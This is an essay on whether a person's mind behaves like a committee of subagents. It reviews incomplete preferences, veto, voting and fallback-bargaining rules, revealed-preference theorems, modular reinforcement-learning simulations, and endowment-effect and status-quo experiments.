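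Traders in a market have written contracts and courts, so they probably meet these conditions better than parts of a mind could. Yet Wentworth and Lorell say that most economists think most real markets have no representative agent. They treat this as a challenge to economists, because anyone who arranged the missing contracts could take a share of the gains. But such contracts may cost more to arrange than they bring in. If so, the parts of a person may not arrange them either.

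### Choosing better without ranking more

Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen reject the conclusion that an agent must complete its preferences to avoid missing gains. They think an agent can leave options unranked and still do well if it follows a suitable rule for making choices in sequence. Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to design AI systems that let people shut them down, which prompted Wentworth and Lorell to write out their argument.

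Suppose a woman prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. A waiter offers her pepperoni and tells her that if she declines, she can choose between anchovy and mushroom. If she treats each choice separately, she may decline the pepperoni, because she doesn't prefer it to anchovy, and then pick mushroom, because she doesn't prefer anchovy to mushroom. She ends up with mushroom when she could have had pepperoni. Thornley proposes that she never choose an option worse than one she has already turned down. Under this rule, once she has declined pepperoni, she must take the anchovy. She avoids the loss without having to form a preference between anchovy and the other two.

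Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) develops this into a general rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each choice, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable at that moment and excludes any that was less acceptable than another of them earlier. Petersen uses the rule to derive conditions under which an agent with incomplete preferences never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The rule builds on one for single choices in Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Bradley argues that rational preferences need not be complete or transitive, as long as they contain no cycle that includes a strict preference.

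According to Petersen, John and David miss gains because they look only one step ahead and keep what they have unless both prefer the alternative. One person with the same incomplete preferences could compare whole plans before the first offer. She would see that refusing every trade between options she hasn't ranked gives her more mushroom and less pepperoni than another plan would, and she could follow that better plan without deciding whether she likes anchovy more than pepperoni.

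This reply assumes that she prefers the gamble with more pepperoni, and philosophers disagree about the principle behind such preferences. Suppose someone cannot rank a week by the sea against a week in the mountains. A coin toss decides which ticket goes into a red envelope and which into a blue one, and the red envelope also gets $10. She seems to have a good reason to take the red envelope, since it offers the same chances of sea and mountains as the blue one, plus $10 either way. Yet however the coin lands, the choice is between one holiday plus $10 and the other holiday, and she may not rank those. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson argue that she must prefer the red envelope. If they are right, even someone without subagents has a reason to prefer the result of John and David's contract.

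One critic objected that Petersen's rule merely completes the agent's preferences at the start, when the agent settles on a plan. Within one known series of offers, the difference may be small, because the woman who plans ahead can accept only the trades that the contract prescribes. But her ranking is still incomplete, so she may choose differently when the offers change. Petersen also argues that earlier choices can narrow later ones only to a limited extent if the agent is unaware of some of its future options.

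Neither side defends the simple veto committee as a model of someone who plans ahead. Wentworth and Lorell expect its members to merge, while Petersen would replace its rule with a better one. If people still cling to what they have, they probably either aren't planning over the whole series of choices or have some other reason for doing so.

### Why inner conflict might last

If subagents can enforce their deals, inner conflict that keeps changing a person's behaviour for years needs an explanation. When a consultant has wavered between work and rest for twenty years, her report subagent and her rest subagent have had thousands of evenings to reach a deal. Feeling torn is weak evidence that they haven't reached one. John still prefers mushroom to anchovy after signing, and a person whose subagents had settled everything might likewise act consistently and still regret what she gave up.

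One explanation is that her subagents cannot check each other's claims. Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo (2011), in *Resource Allocation in the Brain*, model a coordinator that divides limited resources among brain systems, each of which has private information about what its own task requires. Fair terms are hard to find when parts can gain by overstating their needs.

In other cases there may be no failed deal to explain. Another critic imagines a man who is about to have children and has no preference among the children he might have. Once a child is born, he would refuse to exchange it for another, equally lovable one, even with a small reward added. The contract argument seems to imply that he should make himself willing, before the birth, to accept such exchanges, which he would find appalling. But a full description of the exchange includes losing the child he already cares about, so he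 misses no gain by refusing.

Livnat and Pippenger (2006), in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, propose a more general reason for inner conflict. They analysed decision-making structures mathematically and found that, under natural physiological limits, the best system can contain "selfish" agents in conflict with each other, even when the whole system has a single purpose. Natural selection that acts only on the whole animal can therefore produce conflict inside it, even though such conflict seems like a handicap that selection should remove.

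A simple example shows how limits might have this effect. Suppose an animal's brain has room for one small circuit that responds to food and another that responds to predators, but not for a large one that takes in both and computes the best action for survival. The best design may then be for the food circuit always to push towards food, the predator circuit always to push away from predators, and the stronger push to win. When a berry bush stands next to a sleeping wolf, the circuits push in opposite directions. Making the food circuit sensitive to danger would take more connections than the brain has room for.

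Limits of this kind also weaken the contract argument, because the parts would need spare capacity to work out a merged ranking, remember it and enforce it. Even with these limits, though, the animal in the example may choose just as a single agent would by subtracting danger from food. Livnat and Pippenger's result therefore supports the mechanism reading more than the as-if reading, and it shows only that a design with conflicting parts can be the best one.

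### What evolution can find

Wentworth conjectures that evolution searches more easily among designs built from subagents, which would explain why conflicting parts exist. *Selection processes for subagents* (2022), an essay written with his feedback, describes several ways this could happen. An animal that always needs food but only sometimes faces predators might acquire a separate system for hiding, because small changes can produce one more easily than rebuild a single system to handle both goals. Having separate systems also means that a harmful mutation in the hiding system would leave the food system working.

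The essay also argues that many more possible brains contain four small circuits, one for each of four goals, than contain one particular large circuit that serves all four. A search that proceeds by small steps is therefore more likely to find the small circuits. Speed could also favour separate circuits, since an animal that must fight or flee before it knows how strong a predator is may do best to prepare both responses in parallel and then drop one.

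These arguments explain why a brain might have separable parts, but a part that hides from predators need not rank outcomes or bargain. In *Ceaseless Reinvention Leads To Overlapping Solutions*, on Edge, the neuroscientist David Eagleman describes the brain as a machine of conflicting parts with overlapping ways of solving the same problem. Such parts could disagree about methods while serving one goal. A commenter on *Selection processes for subagents* suggests a simpler source of conflict. Nobody can hold a whole future in mind, so the same future may attract a person when she thinks about one aspect of it and repel her when she thinks about another. This explanation is close to the single-utility account with limited attention.

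### Simulated learners with several selves

Simulations can test whether a divided design has any advantage. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared two computer programs that learned by trial and error to keep four internal levels steady, as an animal does with water and sugar. In each run of 30,000 steps, the program moved around a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place, and could detect only the nine squares around it. Each level began at 0.5 and had a target of 5. It fell by 0.004 at every step and rose when the program reached the matching resource, so a program that stayed in one place let its other levels fall.

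The single learner was one neural network that estimated the future reward from each of the four possible moves. Its reward depended on all four levels together. The modular learner had four networks, one for each need. They received the same information, but each got a reward only for its own level. The program added the four estimates for each move and usually made the move with the highest total. Both learners had about 1.09 million parameters, and the team tuned the settings to suit the single learner.

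Programs of this kind usually have to start with random moves to find out what their surroundings contain. The team varied the length of this phase from 1 step to 10,000. The single learner did better with a longer phase, but the modular learner hardly needed one, and after only one random step it did at least as well as the best single learners. The team's explanation is that pursuing one need also makes the program explore in ways that help it meet the others. While thirst determines where the program goes, for example, the network for hunger learns about places that hunger would not have led it to.

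In a second experiment, the team fixed one level at 20 halfway through the run. The modular learner kept the other three levels steady, but the single learner's were badly disturbed and did not clearly recover.

Part of this difference may come from the reward formula. If d₁ to d₄ are the distances of the four levels from their targets, the single learner's reward at each step was the fall in

D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴).

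Each network in the modular learner was rewarded for the fall in its own d². If one level is 1 away from its target and the others are on target, correcting it earns a reward of 1 under either formula. If another level is stuck at 20, which is 15 away from its target, the same correction lowers D only from √50,626 to √50,625, a reward of about 0.002, while the network for the corrected level still earns 1. A single learner rewarded for the fall in d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + d₄² would also earn 1, but the 2022 study did not include such a learner.

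The team extended the work in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In various simulated environments, modular learners again explored without prompting, coped well with change, and kept their levels steady as the number of needs grew. The team suggests that the same principles may explain why people have long described themselves as having multiple selves.

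The modular learner's networks have separate goals, but they don't negotiate as a committee would, because none of them can veto an action or make a concession now in return for one later. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes them as independent subagents that compete when the program selects an action. They compete only in the sense that the program adds up their estimates.

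Related research gives more support to divided designs than to competing goals. In *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* (2024), modular programs handled unfamiliar navigation tasks better than undivided ones, even after the undivided programs had trained for ten times their original training time. The modules did different parts of one job. *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants* (2025) discusses programs that keep several estimates of value to learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. One established method trains each estimate on a different sample of the same experience. The estimates differ on what will bring reward, but the reward is the same for all of them.

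How a program combines its parts can matter as much as having them. In *Complex Behavior from Simple (Sub)Agents*, a programmer simulated a creature with several goals that draw it towards green circles and one that pushes it away from a red circle. When only the strongest goal decides each step, the creature tours the green circles. When the program adds the goals together, the creature settles in one spot. Adding worked well for Dulberg and colleagues, however. The programmer had hoped to confirm some assumptions about subagents in the human mind, but doubted that this method could prove anything about human psychology.

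Dulberg and colleagues' results weaken the objection that inner conflict could never benefit an animal. To learn whether people are built this way, researchers would need a prediction they can test in people. One such prediction is that someone who permanently lost one drive, such as hunger, would still meet her other needs with little disturbance. But a single learner that added up the squared distances might do the same.

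## Other internal voting and bargaining rules, and what choices can reveal

A veto committee often cannot choose from a menu, so subagents might instead vote, add up points, compromise or take turns. Each rule predicts different choices.

Suppose a woman looking for a flat has three subagents, which care about rent, her commute and space. The rent and commute subagents both rank four flats A, B, C, D, from best to worst. The space subagent ranks them B, C, D, A. Under a points rule, each subagent gives a flat one point for every flat on the menu that the subagent ranks below it, and she takes the flat with the highest total. Under a compromise rule, she uses the same points but takes the flat whose lowest score from any subagent is highest.

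| Rule | Choice from A and B | Choice from A, B, C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | A | A |
| Points | A | B |
| Compromise | A or B | B |
| Taking turns | A two times in three, otherwise B | A two times in three, otherwise B |
| Veto | Keeps A or B, whichever she has | Keeps A or B, whichever she has |

Under the points rule, A beats B by two points to one when they are the only options. Adding C and D, which she would never choose, makes B beat A by seven to six. This happens because all three subagents rank C and D below B, but the space subagent ranks them above A.

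This breaks the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that a person who chooses an option from a menu must also choose it from any smaller menu that contains it. A single ranking can explain someone's choices from every menu if and only if those choices satisfy this condition. Choices that break it are a problem for the single-utility account, unless noise, limited attention or something else can explain them. Taking turns is harder to detect. If each subagent decides on one day in three, the person's choice from an unchanged menu varies from day to day, and an observer could easily mistake this for noise.

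### Majority voting and cycles

Suppose instead that the three subagents rank three flats as follows.

| Subagent | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | A | B | C |
| Commute | B | C | A |
| Space | C | A | B |

The rent and space subagents prefer A to B, the rent and commute subagents prefer B to C, and the commute and space subagents prefer C to A. Each subagent has a transitive ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. A dealer could therefore take this woman's money just as he took the stamp collector's. A veto committee with the same members would refuse every swap.

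A majority vote doesn't settle which of the three flats she should take, since each loses to one of the others. If she compares two and then compares the winner with the third, she always ends up with the flat she considers last. Starting with A and B, for example, she keeps A and then drops it for C.

Unequal votes often make no difference. If the subagents have 40, 35 and 25 per cent of the vote, any two of them still outvote the third, and the cycle remains. If one subagent has more than half, it decides every comparison, and she chooses like a single agent with that subagent's ranking.

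Early critics of utility theory pointed to cycles like this. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued from experimental evidence and theory that in many economic situations utility theory cannot describe people's preferences even approximately, because a utility function requires transitive preferences. But a cycle is weak evidence for subagents. A person who compares flats two at a time, counting the criteria on which each is better, will produce the same cycle, and her three criteria need not be agents.

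### Enough rankings fit any choices

Several theorems show that economists can infer little about a person's subagents from her choices without further assumptions, even though different rules predict different choices.

Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler's *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (2002) considers a person who makes one choice from every possible menu. A set of rankings explains her choices if, for each menu, at least one of the rankings puts her choice first. In an example taken from Luce and Raiffa, a diner chooses chicken when the restaurant offers steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. Two rankings explain this, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. A single agent who infers from the frog's legs that the kitchen is good enough to trust with a steak would make the same choices.

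Kalai and colleagues proved that N − 1 rankings can explain any choices from N options. Let b be an option that the person does not choose from the full menu. Each of the other N − 1 options gets a ranking that puts it first and b second. If she chooses something other than b from a menu, the ranking that starts with her choice explains it. If she chooses b, some option x must be missing from the menu, because she doesn't choose b from the full one. The ranking with x first and b second then explains her choice.

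With four options, there are 20,736 possible patterns of choice. A single ranking can explain only 24 of them, but any pattern can be explained with three. Kalai and colleagues therefore suggest judging an explanation by how few rankings it needs. With N options, the share of patterns that need fewer than N − 1 rankings shrinks towards zero as N grows, so random choices among many options nearly always fail this test.

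The smallest number of rankings that fits a person's choices can still be a poor guide to how they choose. A polite guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake needs four rankings if there are 16 slices, although one ranking by size and a rule against taking the largest slice describe her choices perfectly. A voter who lines up 100 candidates from left to right and picks the middle one from any odd-sized group needs between 41 and 91 rankings. Kalai and colleagues note that a better explanation would be two opposed rationales that the voter balances against each other. Their method can't represent this balancing because it lets only one ranking decide each choice.

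### Weighted preferences

A person might instead combine all her rankings in every choice, giving some more weight than others. Green and Hojman (2007) use this idea in *Choice, Rationality and Welfare Measurement* to explain choices that no single ranking fits. They infer the conflicting preferences from the choices. Usually several sets of preferences fit, so they describe all of them and calculate limits on how much better or worse off a change could make the person.

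In a later paper, *Monotonic Aggregation of Preferences and the Rationalization of Choice Functions* (2015), the same two economists ask which choices a given rule can produce if the weights are free to vary. They consider rules that satisfy three conditions. A small change in the weights cannot make a previously unacceptable option win, the names of the options don't matter, and the rule is monotonic. Monotonic means that if a person chooses A, and some weight then moves to a ranking that places A higher but leaves the other options in the same order, she must still choose A.

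Green and Hojman prove that almost every rule of this kind can produce any set of choices. Suppose there are four options and all 24 possible rankings have equal weight. No option is then favoured, so every menu ends in a tie. Breaking all the ties requires control over 17 differences in score: one for each of the six pairs, two for each of the four menus of three, and three for the full menu. Since the 24 weights must add up to 1, 23 can vary freely. Under almost every monotonic rule, small changes to the weights can break all these ties in favour of the observed choices.

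The points rule is one of the rare exceptions. An option's points on any menu equal the total support it would get in head-to-head votes against each of the other options. An option that loses all of those votes gets fewer points than average, so it cannot win when every option is available.

Restricting the number of rankings also makes the theory testable. Green and Hojman give the example of someone dividing a dollar with another person. She can keep all of it, 75 cents or 50 cents. Offered any two of these amounts, she keeps the larger, but offered all three, she keeps 75 cents. Suppose a selfish subagent has a weight of 0.6 and a fair-minded one 0.4. The selfish subagent wins every vote between two options. With three options, suppose an option earns a subagent's full weight if that subagent ranks it first, 0.7 of the weight if second and nothing if last. Keeping the whole dollar then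 scores 0.6, keeping 75 cents 0.7 and keeping 50 cents 0.4.

Two subagents can produce this compromise, but under a monotonic rule they can never make someone choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Whenever the subagents disagree about a pair, the one with more weight wins, so all the person's choices between pairs follow that subagent's ranking. Two subagents also can't make her choose an option from all three if she rejects it when it is paired with each of the others. Either pattern would refute a theory limited to two subagents, but a theory that allowed a third could explain it.

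Another way to make predictions is to restrict what the subagents want. If every subagent prefers a cheaper car to an otherwise identical one, Green and Hojman's typical rule never selects the more expensive car. A person who values money and has a single utility function would also avoid the more expensive car, so this prediction cannot distinguish the two accounts.

### Knowing the rule is not enough

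A theory typically can't avoid these problems just by stating exactly how the subagents reach decisions. *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models* (Ambrus and Rozen, 2015) shows that even with a fully specified rule, a theory usually has no testable implications unless it also limits the number of subagents.

In their models, the person combines the subagents' utility functions by a rule that may depend on the menu and has some simple properties. An earlier version, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2008), measures how far a person's choices depart from those of a single agent and examines how many utility functions would explain them. If changing the unit used for all the utilities does not change the choice, then, apart from exceptional cases, at most five utility functions ("reasons") are needed for each departure from the independence of irrelevant alternatives ("mistake").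 A person choosing from a finite set of options can make only a limited number of mistakes, so enough subagents can explain them all.

The diner who orders steak only when frog's legs are available shows why extra subagents have so much power. Suppose each subagent votes for its favourite dish on the menu, and the dish with the most votes wins. Her main subagent prefers steak and has half a vote, while three more subagents have one vote each.

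| Subagent | Votes | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Main | ½ | Steak, chicken, frog's legs |
| Steak-lover | 1 | Steak, chicken, frog's legs |
| Chicken-lover | 1 | Chicken, steak, frog's legs |
| Frog's-leg-lover | 1 | Frog's legs, chicken, steak |

When the restaurant offers all three dishes, the three extra subagents each vote for a different one, so the main subagent's half vote makes steak the winner. When frog's legs are off the menu, the subagent that wanted them switches to chicken, which wins by 2 votes to 1½. The extra subagents therefore change her choice between steak and chicken without affecting what she orders from the full menu.

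If a small group of subagents like this can correct each mistake without changing the choices from other menus, the number needed grows in proportion to the number of mistakes. Ambrus and Rozen's proof relies on such a linear relationship between the number of subagents and the choices they can explain.

Ambrus and Rozen conclude that researchers need reliable information about how many selves take part in a decision. Researchers can count the people in a household, but for one person they would need evidence other than her choices, or a reason to fix the number of selves before looking at the choices. Adding a subagent after each surprising choice has the same problem as adding a new hidden state each time.

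### Two subagents that compromise

In *Reason-based choice*, De Clippel and Eliaz (2012) limit the subagents to two and state exactly how the two bargain. They wanted to explain two patterns they considered well established. In the compromise effect, adding an extreme option makes people more likely to choose an intermediate one. In the attraction effect, adding an option that is clearly worse than only one of the others makes people more likely to choose that better option.

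An option's score for a subagent is the number of available options that the subagent ranks below it. For an option x on menu S, and subagents 1 and 2, we can write the two scores as s₁(x, S) and s₂(x, S). The person chooses the option with the highest value of

min{s₁(x, S), s₂(x, S)}.

The minimum is the lower of the two scores. If several options tie for the highest minimum, the rule selects all of them, so she might take any one.

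Suppose two flats have the same rent, but A is near better schools and B is closer to work. One subagent cares about the commute and the other about schools. The brackets in the table give the commute subagent's score, then the schools subagent's.

| Available flats | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | – | A or B |
| C has the shortest commute and the worst schools | (0, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | B |
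| C is worse than B in both respects, but has a shorter commute than A | (0, 2) | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | B |
| C is worse than both A and B in both respects | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | A or B |

With only A and B, each flat has a minimum score of 0, so she might take either. If C has the shortest commute and the worst schools, B becomes the intermediate option and its minimum rises to 1, while A and C each have a minimum of 0. She therefore takes B, which is the compromise effect. If C is instead worse than B in both respects but closer to work than A, B's minimum again rises to 1 while A's stays at 0, so she takes B, which is the attraction effect. If C is worse than both A and B in both respects, it raises both of their minimums to 1 and doesn't affect her choice.

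Adding the two scores would explain only one of the two effects. In the third row of the table, B totals 3 and A totals 2, so adding produces the attraction effect. In the second row, every flat totals 2, so adding gives the intermediate flat no advantage. That flat wins because the rule favours the less satisfied subagent.

The rule is called fallback bargaining after a procedure that gives the same result. If both subagents have the same favourite, the person chooses it. Otherwise, each subagent also accepts its second choice, then its third, and so on until both accept the same option. The procedure also explains the voter who always picks the middle candidate. If one subagent ranks 99 candidates from left to right and the other ranks them from right to left, the fiftieth is the first candidate both accept. Two subagents that compromise can thus explain choices that would require dozens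 of rankings if only one ranking decided each choice.

Two self-interested bargainers can reach the same result by making offers. One proposes an option, and the other accepts or rejects it. A rejected option is eliminated, and the bargainer who rejected it makes the next proposal. If they never agree, the last remaining option wins.

On the menu where C has the shortest commute and the worst schools, a commute subagent that proposes first will propose B. If it proposed C, the schools subagent could reject C and be sure of getting B. If it proposes B, the schools subagent should accept, because a rejection would leave A and C. The schools subagent would then have to propose one of them, and the commute subagent could get C by accepting it or by rejecting A. This is bargaining in the full sense of the hypothesis, with offers and refusals that depend on what would happen next.

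A single agent might show the same two effects if she can learn something from the menu. De Clippel and Eliaz discuss Emir Kamenica's argument that, in some markets, well-informed buyers influence which products a seller offers, so an uninformed buyer can sensibly learn from the range of products. They object that people also show the effects in experiments where no seller is trying to influence them. This counts against Kamenica's market explanation, but people might still bring habits from shops into the laboratory.

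### What would refute the compromise model

The conditions that de Clippel and Eliaz impose on fallback bargaining show which choices it rules out. They first assume that a researcher knows the two rankings. The rule must treat both subagents equally, ignore the options' names, and use only the rankings of available options. They prove that fallback bargaining is the only such rule that also satisfies five conditions:

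- The person never chooses an option if both subagents prefer another available one.
- If she adds an option that is worse, for both subagents, than something she was willing to choose, she is now willing to choose exactly those of her earlier choices that both subagents prefer to the new option.
- If she is willing to choose either of two options, no available option lies between them in both rankings.
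- If she loses an option that was not her only acceptable choice, at least one of the options she was willing to choose before remains acceptable.
- If she is willing to choose either of two options, and losing some third option would make one of them unacceptable, then losing some third option must also make the other unacceptable.

Researchers usually see only choices, so De Clippel and Eliaz also give conditions that can be checked from observed choices alone. If a person is willing to choose only x from the pair x and y, both subagents must prefer x. If she is willing to choose either, the subagents must disagree.

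Cyclic choices between pairs therefore refute the model, because each subagent would need a cyclic ranking. The model also fails if the subagents disagree about every pair in a menu of three and she does not settle on a single option. The subagents then rank the three in opposite orders, so the same option is in the middle of both rankings, and she should choose it. Her compromises must also fit along a line. For example, if she picks b as the compromise between a and c, d cannot be the compromise both between a and b and between b and c.

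The choices of the person who divided the dollar also contradict fallback bargaining, although she seems to compromise. Fallback bargaining gives both subagents equal influence, so it never picks a definite winner from a pair they disagree about. When she can keep only the whole dollar or 75 cents, she always keeps the whole dollar, so both subagents must prefer it. They should then never let her choose 75 cents when the whole dollar is available, but she does when 50 cents is a third option. Green and Hojman's model can explain her choices because it gives the selfish subagent more weight.

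To test fallback bargaining, a researcher also needs to know when a person is equally willing to choose either option, and a single choice of A over B cannot show this. De Clippel and Eliaz point to experiments in which about half the participants choose A and half choose B, but two equally large groups with firm and opposite preferences would give the same result. Repeated choices by the same person would be better evidence.

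If the choices fit the model, they reveal much about the subagents' rankings but not everything. They don't show which subagent is number 1 and which is number 2, and there can be more than one way to join up parts of the rankings. For example, if both subagents prefer a and b to c and d but disagree about the order within each pair, the choices don't show whether the subagent that prefers a to b also prefers c to d.

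| | Subagent 1 | Subagent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First possibility | a, b, c, d | b, a, d, c |
| Second possibility | a, b, d, c | b, a, c, d |

Both possibilities give the same choices from every menu. If a or b is available, the person never takes c or d, and if only c and d are available, she might take either. De Clippel and Eliaz show that choices can't reveal which subagent has which ranking, and that the only other uncertainty is about how the subagents rank options that are irrelevant in this way. For any menu, the options that matter are the smallest group that both subagents prefer to everything outside it, and choices determine the two rankings of that group.

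This limits what anyone can learn about a subagent's character. Suppose a is a demanding job, b is a job that leaves more time for family, c is a competitive sport and d is a family outing, and both subagents care more about either job than about either weekend activity. Her choices could show that the subagents disagree about both jobs and weekends, but not whether the subagent that prefers the demanding job also prefers the competitive sport. Describing one subagent as consistently ambitious across her life would therefore go beyond the evidence.

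### One subagent for each menu

Bhardwaj and LiCalzi (2026), in *Choice via Dual Ownership*, assume that the menu determines which of two preferences governs a choice. The person chooses the option ranked highest by the preference that "owns" the menu. For example, a quick subagent might handle choices between two options and a reflective one might handle longer menus.

A researcher can refute this model without knowing which subagent owns which menu. Suppose a person chooses x from a large menu but something else from a smaller menu that still contains x. No single consistent preference could explain both choices, so the two menus must have different owners. Now suppose there are three nested menus, each containing all the options in the next. If the person chooses a different option from each, and all three choices are on the smallest menu, then each menu must have a different owner, so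 two subagents taking turns by menu could not have made these choices.

Stricter versions of the model rule out more patterns of choice. In one, ownership can pass from one subagent to the other only once as a menu grows. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi prove that choices fit this version exactly when they violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives at most once along any sequence of ever larger menus. In another version, one subagent owns every pair, and either may own each larger menu. Choices between pairs then reveal the first subagent's whole ranking. Choices from larger menus may reveal only part of the other's ranking, because they provide evidence of it only where the person departs from the first subagent's ranking.

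In the version closest to fallback bargaining, the subagent whose favourite the other ranks higher gets to choose from the menu. If there is a tie, either favourite may win. This rule predicts the attraction effect. When C is worse than B in both respects but closer to work than A, the schools subagent gives B a score of 1 and the commute subagent gives A a score of 0, so the commute subagent gets to choose and takes B.

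It does not predict the compromise effect. When C has the shortest commute and the worst schools, each subagent ranks the other's favourite last, so the person might take A or C but never B. Fallback bargaining predicts that she will always take B from the same menu. Researchers can use this difference to tell whether two subagents compromise or one gets its way.

Choices also only partly reveal the rankings behind this version. Suppose the options fall into m groups, where both subagents prefer everything in one group to everything in the next but disagree within each group. If no group can be divided further this way, 2^(m − 1) pairs of rankings fit the same choices. With five such groups, 16 pairs fit, so two researchers with perfect data could still describe different subagents.

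### Inferring what is good for a person

Economists often want to know whether a policy makes people better off, which is difficult to judge when people's choices are inconsistent. Green and Hojman count a change as an improvement if it is better under all the preferences they have inferred. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, object to basing judgements about welfare on inferred objectives. They argue that a set of preferences that represents someone's choices only restates those choices, so it cannot settle what is good for her when the choices conflict.

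Bernheim and Rangel propose a rule that uses the choices directly. A person unambiguously chooses x over y if she never chooses y when x is available. The woman dividing a dollar never keeps 50 cents when she could keep the whole dollar, so by this rule keeping the whole dollar is better. Requiring her two subagents to agree gives no answer, because the fair-minded one prefers to keep 50 cents. Bernheim and Rangel add that Green and Hojman's method can disagree with ordinary welfare economics even when a person's choices are consistent. If a selfish subagent always outvotes a fair-minded one, her choices match those of a consistently selfish person, but her inferred subagents disagree.

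The two approaches agree if a person follows fallback bargaining. When both subagents prefer x to y, she never chooses y while x is available. When they disagree and x and y are the only options, she might choose either. The subagents are therefore unanimous exactly when her choices are unambiguous, so a researcher could judge her welfare without mentioning subagents.

Bernheim and Rangel's rule never produces a cycle, but it can leave important comparisons open. Suppose the flat-hunter who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A takes A when all three are available. The rule ranks A above B and B above C, because she never chooses B when she could have A, or C when she could have B. But it does not rank A above C, because she takes C when those are the only two on offer.

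## Experiments and field data on path dependence

Experiments can show how path-dependent people are, and whether they refuse both to swap A for B and to swap B for A, as the veto rule predicts. Other kinds of path dependence, such as when the price someone names drifts towards the first number they heard, need a different explanation.

### Mugs and chocolate

Knetsch (1989), in *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves*, tested swaps in both directions with students at the University of Victoria. He gave everyone in one class a coffee mug, asked them to fill in a short questionnaire, and then offered to exchange the mug for a large bar of Swiss chocolate. A second class got the chocolate first and could exchange it for a mug, and a third chose between the two. To swap, a student only had to hold up a piece of coloured paper.

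| Class | Students | Ended with the mug | Ended with the chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the mug first | 76 | 89% | 11% |
| Had the chocolate first | 87 | 10% | 90% |
| Had neither | 55 | 56% | 44% |

The share of students who kept the mug and the share who kept the chocolate add up to 179%. They would add up to about 100% if each student had one firm ranking and nothing else mattered. Assuming that the classes had similar tastes, at least 79% of the students would have kept whichever item they were given, as a veto committee predicts. The veto rule makes no prediction about the third class, who started with neither item but still chose one.

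A single agent can refuse both swaps too. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people are loss-averse, meaning they give a loss more weight than an equal gain. Suppose a mug is worth 6 to a student, chocolate is worth 5, and losses count double. Trading the mug for chocolate would mean a loss of 12 and a gain of 5, so she keeps the mug. Trading the chocolate for a mug would mean a loss of 10 and a gain of 6, so she keeps the chocolate. Her swaps are transitive and contain no cycle, so some veto committee would make the same ones. The same is true for anyone whose swaps fit this simple kind of loss aversion.

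Knetsch's second test makes it less likely that most students kept their item just because they hardly cared which one they had and swapping was slightly inconvenient. He gave 41 students two smaller chocolate bars each and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell both. He gave another 39 students two dollars each and asked how many bars they would want in return. A random draw set the actual terms, so students did best by answering honestly. Students who started with chocolate valued a bar at about $1.83 on average, and students who started with money at about $0.90. Both groups followed much the same procedure, so the effort of trading can hardly explain a gap that large.

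A committee of two produces this gap if one member values a chocolate bar at $1.83 and the other at $0.90. The first member vetoes selling the bar for less than $1.83, and the second vetoes paying more than $0.90 for it. In general, a committee sells at its highest member's valuation and buys at its lowest member's, so there is no gap if all the members agree on what something is worth.

Knetsch's procedure offers weak support for that last prediction. Before the real exchange, the students stated a selling price for an imaginary ticket worth $2.50, and only 3 of the 80 asked for too much. This fits the prediction because every member of a committee would agree about the value of $2.50. The support is weak because no money changed hands at that stage and Knetsch had already stopped the experiment in four other groups where too many students answered wrongly.

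The effect also depends on how experimenters run the exchange. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler found that certain procedural changes make it disappear. For example, a student who thinks the mug is a present may feel it would be rude to hand it back, and her refusal would then be weak evidence of how she ranks mugs and chocolate. John List found that experienced traders of collectibles swap much more readily than novices. A committee could explain this if dealers see a collectible mainly as money and all the members agree about money. A single agent who has learned that swaps are usually safe would behave the same way.

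In Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin's newer version of loss aversion, people measure losses against what they expected to have, not necessarily what they own. Heffetz and List (2011), in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, varied only how likely people were to end up with a mug or a pen. They found no evidence that expectations alone could reproduce any of Knetsch's effect. In *Randomizing Endowments* (2014), the experimenters told people they might be forced to exchange their item whatever they decided. If Kőszegi and Rabin are right, a higher chance of a forced exchange should make people more willing to trade, but the results contradicted this prediction.

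If a committee satisfies the independence axiom, the chance of a forced exchange should not affect whether it agrees to trade. Suppose a student who keeps her mug has a 30% chance of being forced to exchange it for chocolate. The member that prefers the mug still does better than it would if she swapped for certain, so it still vetoes the swap. The older form of loss aversion, in which people compare outcomes with what they own, is also compatible with continued refusal. These experiments therefore count against one rival of the committee model, but not against this older form of loss aversion.

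### The pull of the status quo

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, tested whether people favour an existing arrangement even when they only read about it. They gave 486 students hypothetical decisions. In one, the student inherits a large sum and chooses among four investments. Some versions described the inheritance as cash, while others said it was already in one of the four investments and that the cost of moving it was insignificant. The share of students choosing municipal bonds was 32% when the inheritance was in cash, 47% when it was already in those bonds, and 21% when it was in another of the investments.

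Let N be the share who choose an option when nothing is yet in place. Across all the questions of this type, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that

share choosing it when it is already in place = 0.17 + 0.83N

share choosing it when something else is in place = 0.83N.

If two options were equally popular, 58.5% of students would therefore choose each one when it was the existing option. By the same reasoning as for the mugs, at least 17% would keep whichever option was the existing one, a much lower minimum than Knetsch's 79%.

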